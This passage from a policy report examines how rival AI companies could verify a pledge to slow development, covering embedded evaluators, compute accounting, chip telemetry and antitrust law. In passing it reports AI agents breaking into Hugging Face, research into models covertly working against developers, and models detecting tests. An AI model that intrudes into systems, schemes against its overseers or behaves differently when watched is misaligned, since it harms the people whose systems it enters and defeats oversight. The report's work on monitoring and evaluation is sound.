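In the same piece, Anthropic describes detectability as a lower standard than verifiability. A can detect cheating by B if some breaches would come to light, for instance because an unhappy engineer talks to a journalist. But if most breaches would stay hidden, A learns little from hearing of none. To verify that B is keeping its promise, A needs checks that would almost certainly catch B if it cheated.

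### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Anthropic says AI is an unusually hard case because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a company that quietly carries on could take the lead.

A company can use the same chips to train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next, so an inspector who counts company B's chips can estimate how much training B could do, but not how much it is doing.

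A pledge to slow down needs almost as much monitoring as a pledge to stop. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. In one respect a slowdown is even harder to check. An inspector can prove a breach of a ban on all training by finding any training at all, but to check a 15% cap on capabilities research, the inspector has to sort all of B's work into categories and add it up.

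Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of successful verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could inspect the other's declared sites and, for 13 years, keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that bitter rivals will sometimes let each other's inspectors in. But those inspectors had a much easier job than inspectors of AI companies would. The treaty banned the missiles entirely and they had no civilian use, so finding one could prove a breach, whereas finding a chip or data centre wouldn't prove that an AI company had broken its pledge. Detecting a violation also didn't resolve the dispute. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the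 treaty in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. If AI companies argued about a breach for five years, the race would probably end before they settled it.

Anthropic itself says that such regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Goldstein lists five challenges to the whole idea, including the shortage of time and the poor fit of past arms control.

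Inspections of nuclear power plants may be a better model than inspections of missiles. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, and one precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. These inspectors monitor a legal activity from the inside, much as an evaluator would at an AI company.

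### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable. They would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Embedded evaluators would be less independent than bank supervisors, who work for the state and whom the bank can't replace.

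Evaluators need to work inside the company because outsiders see a model too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The case for inside evaluators is even stronger when a pledge limits training, because any forbidden training is finished by the time outsiders see the model.

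Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

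METR published its first findings under this arrangement on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is a good sign that METR could contradict Anthropic in public.

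METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the other publication, is less reassuring. It examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

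These redactions matter a lot to anyone who wants to check METR's reasoning. They might matter less to a rival under a pledge, because B only needs to know whether A stayed within the limit, not how A trains its models. A pledge could give evaluators the right to publish a monthly verdict that no company could redact: "within the limit", "over the limit" or "we could not tell".

METR's work at Anthropic so far has covered risk and acceleration, not compliance with a slowdown. To check a pledge, evaluators would also need to see how company A divides its computing power, who uses its unreleased models, and what it pays outside cloud providers. They could still miss a project that A's managers ran elsewhere.

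OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

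Mowshowitz is glad that credible evaluators are involved at all, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He seems right, and the arrangement would certainly be too narrow for checking a pledge, since a company could do restricted work in a training run that the agreement doesn't cover, or in the fifth month.

Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have also called for embedded evaluators, according to the open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their companies and Meta do not appear to have announced arrangements as detailed as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

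### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators. The open letter, which has more than 100 signatories, sets minimum conditions for such arrangements. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluators should have full editorial control. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

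METR is in a fairly strong position to meet these conditions. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it could probably keep operating if it lost access to any one company. Accenture is a harder case because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. It is less clear who pays for each assessment.

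Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company has a reason to please it, because the evaluator wants to be invited back. Companies A to D could avoid this problem by paying into a common fund and letting the pledge's adjudicator appoint the evaluators, so that no company could dismiss its own. The adjudicator would also have to act on the evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or have little influence on decisions.

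### Records of computing use

An evaluator visiting B's offices cannot see what 100,000 chips are doing, but B's records might show it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors confirm that the register is accurate, and the company then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a breach.

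Suppose B's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 68 million. If each chip performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, roughly the rate of an H100 in training, B could have used the missing 4 million chip-hours for a hidden training run of 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below a limit of 10²⁵, but two such months would exceed it, so the adjudicator has to add up the gaps over time instead of excusing a small one every month.

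Records can also be false. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the declared jobs and compare the results, but they would need computers that neither side could tamper with. Inspectors could also measure the chips themselves, and researchers have made quick progress on this in 2026.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training is easy to recognise partly because it includes a step that changes the model's weights. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. They tested the classifier on each disguise after hardening it against the others, and it caught at least 99% of training in three of the four cases.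 *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) attempts a similar classification using measurements that chips already report, which adds no overhead.

A company could also cheat by training a model on the capacity that customers leave spare while the chip does its declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a check for this. The check compares the chip's electrical current with the pattern the declared work should produce, so anything extra is suspicious, whether or not it looks like training.

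These experiments are promising, but 97% accuracy alone is not enough to check a large company. If a method wrongly flagged 3% of chips in permitted use, one check of 100,000 such chips would raise 3,000 false alarms. The method also wouldn't show whether B is using a new model to design the next one, because a model that writes research code for B looks much like one that writes code for a customer.

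### Chip counts and power

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if companies and governments let them in. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a determined cheat could spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors might eventually be able to check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world, since the delay limits how far it can be from each server, though a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

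A site's power use shows how busy it is, but some of that power goes to serving customers. A sudden fall in power use would be good evidence that a company had switched chips off, but most pledges would let it keep them on, so it could comply without using less power.

Small experiments are almost impossible to find this way. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so a company that was cheating would eventually have to test them at a larger scale, which is easier to notice.

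### Employees and released models

Employees can report breaches that no instrument would detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Scher suggests as a model, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

Insiders are more likely to expose a hidden project when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that month is 39% if 50 people know, but only 5% if five do. As AI takes over more research, a company will need fewer people to run a hidden project, so this method will probably get weaker just as a pledge becomes more important. Companies could also require at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement every quarter that no restricted work is under way. This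 would take little effort, though Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent cheater.

If the pledge bans releases, tests of released models reveal a breach immediately. For other limits, they provide only late and indirect evidence. If C's new model is much better than its declared training can explain, inspectors have a reason to investigate. But researchers can't precisely predict a model's capabilities from its training run, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. These tests also miss any model that a company keeps secret.

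### Which limits companies can check today

In the table, "good" means a method would probably reveal a large breach at a site the company has declared, "some" means it might provide a clue, and a dash means it is of little use. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that the companies cooperate.

| Restricted act | Embedded evaluators | Computing records | Chip counts and power | Employees | Released models | Checkable today? |
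|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | Good | Good | Some | Good | Some | Mostly, at declared sites |
| Release of new models | Good | Some | – | Good | Good | Yes |
| Use of a new model to build the next one | Good | Some | – | Some | – | Partly, if evaluators can read usage logs |
| Capabilities research above a set share | Some | Some | – | Some | Some | Partly, on declared computers |

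A halt on releases is the easiest promise to check, but it slows development least. A research cap is the hardest to check, because evaluators have to count chips and also judge what each experiment is for. A 60-day wait before a new model may do research is somewhat easier. Evaluators need to know which model is waiting and whether anyone has used it for research, and the company's logs should show both if nobody has altered them.

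### Readiness and cost

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large AI projects. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. The human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but states could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

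Estimates vary of how long it would take to develop ways of verifying a slowdown. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most methods needed years of research, but that engineers could design and test one device, a secure processor attached to an existing chip, in less than two years. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted.

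*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a system that could be installed faster, within weeks or months, using network taps made from existing components. The target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a company with $10 billion of chips, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. Nobody has built the system yet, so these targets are untested.

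Most of this research assumes the hardest case, in which a government helps its own companies cheat. A, B, C and D are easier to check because they answer to the same courts, and their employees can talk to a lawyer or a regulator without betraying their country. Evaluators, records and whistleblowers might therefore be enough to verify a moderate slowdown among American companies in 2027, but verifying a deep one that includes E would probably require the hardware or much more intrusive inspections. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its new dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

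### The chance of catching a hidden project

A weak check can become fairly strong if inspectors repeat it. Suppose each monthly check has a 20% chance of catching a hidden project at B. The chance that B escapes six checks in a row is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so inspectors have about a 74% chance of catching the project within six months.

This assumes that the checks are independent, so a project that escapes one is no more likely than any other to escape the next. Real checks often fail for the same reason every time. Suppose half of all hidden projects are in buildings that inspectors never visit, and each monthly check has a 40% chance of catching any one of the rest. The average chance of catching a project in the first month is still 20%, but the chance within six months is only 48%, and it never rises above 50% however long the inspections continue. Adding a second method that can catch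 projects the first one misses therefore helps more than using the first one more often.

Clean results should also make A more confident that B is holding back. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance of this, and the checks never raise false alarms about honest companies. After six clean checks, A's confidence should rise to 72% if the checks are independent, but only to 56% if they can't reach half the projects. Both figures are above the 50% that A needs in the assurance game.

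But honest companies do cause false alarms. If each of four companies has a 5% chance of causing one every month, the chance of at least one within six months is 71%, even if nobody cheats. The working draft on compute verification warns that an agreement would collapse if its members treated every technical fault as a breach, and that a cheat would exploit the agreement if they dismissed every alarm as a fault. A pledge should therefore set out what a company must disclose after an alarm, and what else it must disclose if the first explanation fails.

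Detection also has to come early enough to matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause agreed by two countries while computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the beginning, but less than six if it waited two years to cheat, because it would have many more chips. With the 20% check, the chance of detecting the cheating before the follower caught up would fall from 93% to about 74%.

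Keeping that chance high takes more monitoring every month, and eventually it costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In the paper's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the pause last 31.8 months, while doubling it would make any pause unsustainable. The figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that anyone making a long pledge should fund better checks from the first day.

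### Trade secrets and security

A company may have honest reasons to refuse access. Anthropic says that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive, and that some safety information could help malicious actors. An evaluator who worked at one company and then at a rival would probably remember what they had learned at the first. If hackers stole a model's weights through an inspector's account, outsiders would gain the lead that the pledge was supposed to protect.

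Hackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in a later one, attackers systematically searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation with staff inside several frontier companies would attract much more capable hackers.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), a working draft, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing companies' secrets. In its design, A would keep its own records and give inspectors only hashes of them, which would reveal any later change to the records. The inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and A would enter the matching records into a sealed computer that would release only an answer in a pre-agreed format. Until something like this exists, companies can reduce the risk of exposing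 secrets by requiring evaluators to work on company laptops, as METR does at Anthropic, and by limiting what evaluators may publish about compliance to a monthly verdict.

These precautions answer most objections to access in general, though A might still have a good reason to reject a particular evaluator. A pledge could let each company turn down two of the evaluators that the adjudicator proposes, but not a third. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. If the pledge did this, the adjudicator could declare a breach once A had kept the evaluators out for more than 14 days, without having to prove what A was doing.

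## Keeping the agreement within competition law

The adjudicator, shared auditor and monthly verdicts described above would help companies A, B, C and D trust each other, but they would also give a court evidence that the four competitors had agreed to hold back their products. Such an agreement may be illegal in the United States, however good the reason for it.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

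Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing how an agreement helps competition against how it harms it. But a few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning the companies lose once the other side proves the agreement, whatever their reasons for making it. These include price fixing, the best-known example, and agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, since rivals would be promising each other to hold back their products.

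In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright, under the per se rule, because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It made an exception for the NCAA, which runs American college sports and had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason instead because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, but the NCAA still lost. AI companies would struggle to use that exception, since each can sell a chatbot without its rivals' help. Courts have also hesitated to apply the per se rule to arrangements that judges have little experience with, which is probably the companies' better argument.

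Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results.

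The engineers' argument is uncomfortably close to the argument for a pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competing teams cut their precautions in order to win, so competition again makes a product dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who bought nothing from the companies. A collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, though far fewer. No company can count on a court's leniency before a trial.

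A friendly administration can't remove the antitrust risk by itself. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. But state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal government decides, and so can customers and other businesses, who bring most antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win get treble damages (three times their losses).

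Suppose A to D have 30 million American subscribers between them, and a court decides that a year's slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. The subscribers have lost $360 million, which is tripled to give damages of $1.08 billion. Each company is liable for the whole amount, so A could end up paying for the other three.

The risk of lawsuits could deter a company from signing. In the assurance contract between A and B, a successful pledge raises A's payoff from 1 to 3. If A's lawyers put the expected cost of lawsuits above 2, A should refuse to sign even if it is certain that B will sign.

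### The legal risk of each kind of pause

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing, and Felstead assessed each of them in his 2025 paper.

| Version | What the companies agree with each other | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses voluntarily | Nothing | Low |
| Formal pausing agreement | To stop when any member's model fails a test | High, possibly illegal per se |
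| Shared auditor | Nothing directly, but each promises the auditor to stop when another's model fails | Moderate |
| Legal requirement | Nothing | None |

A company that decides by itself to pause is fairly safe, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the customers had alleged little more than similar behaviour. Rivals may therefore watch and respond to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm stays slow because it expects that if it sped up, the other would too. But the model requires each firm to see the other's progress, which is hard to arrange without an agreement.

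A formal agreement, such as the trigger clause or the assurance contract drafted above, is the riskiest version because the companies promise each other to curtail research, development and supply. Even a pledge that hasn't reached its threshold might cause legal trouble, because in a criminal case the agreement itself is the offence, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone acted on it. A could reply that a promise which binds nobody yet isn't an agreement, but relying on that argument would be risky.

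Alaga and Schuett thought separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they said they were not antitrust experts. Felstead is less hopeful, because if company A's model fails a test and company B then has to stop, A's failure reduces B's output, whoever the contracts are with. An independent auditor using objective tests would at least give the companies a respectable argument that the rule of reason should apply. Felstead also suggests exploring whether the auditor could count as a standard-setting body, since Congress has already protected such bodies from the per se rule.

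Separate contracts may not be enough, as *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) shows. A Texas cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors, in letters that named all eight. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could be guilty of conspiracy without having agreed among themselves beforehand, because each knew the plan called for all of them to take part and went along with it. Companies that each sign with an auditor because they know the others are signing would be in a similar position.

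OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a safer rival and start assisting it. It could decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help and agree on the details. Felstead therefore thinks that OpenAI could break antitrust law by carrying out the promise.

### Better pledges are also better evidence

Commitment, notice, verification and penalties make a pause work, but Felstead's main point is that they also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Under the trigger clause above, B may have to stop work on its own model the day after A's model fails a test. A plaintiff with a copy of that clause, the auditor's notice and B's computer logs would have little need for a witness to prove the agreement. The posts of 12 September contain none of the seven parts of a complete pledge, so they are little proof of a deal, but they also give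 a rival little reason to slow down.

Vague wording can't solve this, because a vague pledge doesn't work. But the companies can start with the legally safer parts. Felstead thinks testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and even building models together may be unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would perhaps uphold most such efforts. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models in 2025. Companies A to D could therefore set up the tests and the evaluators now, and postpone the promise to stop until they have legal protection.

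The companies also need to be careful about what they tell each other. Rivals that share price plans or launch dates make collusion easier, even if they never agree on anything. The monthly verdict of "within the limit" or "over the limit" helps because B learns whether A has kept its promise without learning what A is about to release.

### When public statements become an agreement

A court may soon have to decide whether the leaders of four AI companies made an illegal agreement in public. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They are seeking an injunction and treble damages for subscribers nationwide. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act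 lawsuit* that they cite no leaked emails or secret meetings.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. The plaintiffs also present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent.

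The request seems to be weak evidence, since careful companies also ask about the law before doing something legal. A remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may matter more. The day after Altman's statement, he confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the companies were comparing safety tests, that probably does them little harm. If they were discussing how fast to develop new models, those talks could amount to the agreement that is missing from the public posts. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult while the models they pay for keep improving. No court appears to have ruled on these questions yet.

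Altman was right about the first step of Amodei's plan, because each company can admit evaluators without making an agreement with its rivals. A joint limit on pace requires an agreement, and even the waiver Amodei wanted might not cover it. He asked for protection for conversations, so companies could lawfully discuss a limit and still break the law by agreeing to one.

The legal risk depends heavily on how a leader words the promise. If A announces that it will slow down regardless of what its rivals do, it has not agreed anything with anyone. If B then slows down too, a plaintiff has to show more than that the two companies acted alike. Courts look for further signs of a deal, such as private meetings or behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. A slowdown could easily look like such behaviour, because a company that stops alone gets 0 in both payoff tables.

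If one company says it will slow down only if a rival does, it has come close to making an offer. Even if the rival never replies, the FTC may treat the statement as an invitation to collude, under a separate law against unfair methods of competition. In 2006 the FTC settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a conference call that Valassis would stop fighting its only competitor for market share, but would start again if the competitor kept pursuing its customers. That was also a conditional pledge, but about prices and customers. The FTC might well be more lenient with a company that was trying to prevent a catastrophe.

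If every chief executive made the public promise that Stop the AI Race wants, those promises would be the same kind of statements that the subscribers' lawyers have collected. A leader can reduce the legal risk by addressing the promise to the government, for example by backing a law that would make every company pause. US law generally protects rivals that lobby together, and even the subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But a leader who backs a law has not pledged to slow down, and no company has to slow down until the law passes.

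### Ways to get permission

| Route | Who has to act | Who could still bring an antitrust case |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The FTC, states, customers, and the Justice Department if it changes its mind |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | States and customers, and either agency in a particular case |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | The President | Anyone, but the companies would have a special defence |
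| Exemption | Congress | States under their own laws, unless Congress overrides those too |
| Compulsory pause | Congress, or an agency that already has the power | Nobody, as long as the companies only do what the law requires |

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says how the Department would respond to a plan. The Department usually answers that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead saw no legal barrier to AI companies asking for a letter, but suggested they might fear getting no clear answer and attracting an investigation. A favourable letter describes only the Department's present intention, but it would still help, because companies that have shown their whole plan to the government look much less like conspirators.

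Guidelines would cover more companies at once. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines describing which collaborations they would normally not challenge. One safe category covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered research projects that had at least three independent competitors. A useful pause among frontier companies would fit neither category, since it has to include nearly all the leaders.

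The agencies withdrew those guidelines without replacing them. By June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. When the subscribers sued in September, they wrote that there was still no waiver and that no agency had required the companies to slow down.

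Congress could go further by modeling a law on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that Act, courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. In the example above, that would reduce damages from $1.08 billion to $360 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it may not cover a pause. Another model is Felstead's proposed exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

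The other model, which Felstead also recommended in a March 2026 article for Lawfare, is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI, which would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". The bill would let A warn B about a failed test, but it probably wouldn't protect B's promise to stop work when warned.

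The President could act without Congress under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets him approve voluntary company agreements that help provide for national defence and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this only as a subject for future work, but it may be the quickest way to protect a binding pledge among A, B, C and D. However, it depends on the President, and Fortune reported that Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

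Informal encouragement from officials would not shield the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies lost despite arguing that the government had known about and gone along with their scheme to prop up petrol prices. Altman's talks with White House officials about pacing would therefore not protect OpenAI if it agreed on a limit with its rivals.

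According to Felstead, a law requiring companies to stop at a certain danger threshold would be the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term. Amodei wants Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day wait, which comes close to this, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

The US government has already restricted individual companies under other rules. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reported in July, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A company that obeys such an order hasn't conspired with anyone. But these orders restricted access to finished models, and slowing development would require different orders.

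### European law

American permission would not protect the companies in Europe. The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the ban up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

An agreement can escape the ban if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. A pause would have trouble meeting the first condition, though the companies could argue that safer models are better products. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Amodei has requested an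 American waiver, whereas Europe "has nobody to ask". That is slightly too strong, because the European Commission sometimes gives informal guidance on new questions, though this guidance doesn't bind courts.

### Is competition law just an excuse?

Some critics think the companies neither need nor deserve an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A pledge that slows every company equally keeps the leader in front, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

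A slowdown could also be profitable. The company in Dean and Larsen's example moves much of its computing power from capabilities research to serving customers. If all its rivals do the same, it can sell much more without worrying that a better product will take its customers away. This makes the pledge easier to keep, but it is also why competition authorities distrust such agreements. Felstead wants a legal route to a pause, but he too opposes a general exemption. A few companies already dominate much of the AI industry, and he wants conditions that would stop them from using a safety agreement as cover for ordinary collusion.

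The companies have cooperated when their own business was at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, without waiting for a new antitrust exemption. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law still gets in the way of such work and proposes a targeted bipartisan remedy.

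The critics are probably right about tests, evaluators and warnings, which the companies can mostly begin now. They are less convincing about a binding pause, because the engineers' defeat and the subscribers' lawsuit both suggest that the antitrust risk is real. A company that blames antitrust law for not joining a pledge should be able to show that it has requested a business review letter, since requesting one takes little effort compared with pausing. If it hasn't, it may be using the law as an excuse.

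### A clause that waits for permission

Companies that plan to merge often sign a contract that takes effect only if the authorities approve. A pledge could do the same:

> The promises in this pledge to slow or stop work become binding only when (a) the Justice Department has stated in writing that it does not intend to challenge the pledge, and (b) a statute, or an agreement approved under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, protects the signatories against state and private antitrust claims. The signatories will not discuss prices, customers or launch dates. Each signatory gives its records only to the auditor, who tells the others whether that signatory is within the limit. The signatories will seek protection for this pledge alone, and only while it lasts.

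The clause should reduce the risk of signing early, though it can't guarantee that nobody will sue. Its main disadvantage is delay. Under the entry clause drafted earlier, all signatures lapse on 30 June 2027 if no group has formed, so permission granted after that date would come too late. The drafter could extend the deadline by a day for every day an application is pending. Meanwhile, each company could admit evaluators on the day it signs, which doesn't require its rivals' agreement.

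## Making a broken promise costly

A lawful pledge still needs a consequence for companies that break it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, company A gains 1 by racing while B holds back, so A has a reason to keep its word only if it would lose more than that by breaking it. The closest thing to a joint pledge so far, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, has no penalty.

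### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", takes its name from the term Donald Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed it with Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Pichai for Google, Musk for SpaceXAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, its president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and its chief Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

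Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in most detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
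2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord does not require them to slow down, and its commitments do not depend on what rivals do. The signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, so the accord amounts to six unilateral commitments in one document.

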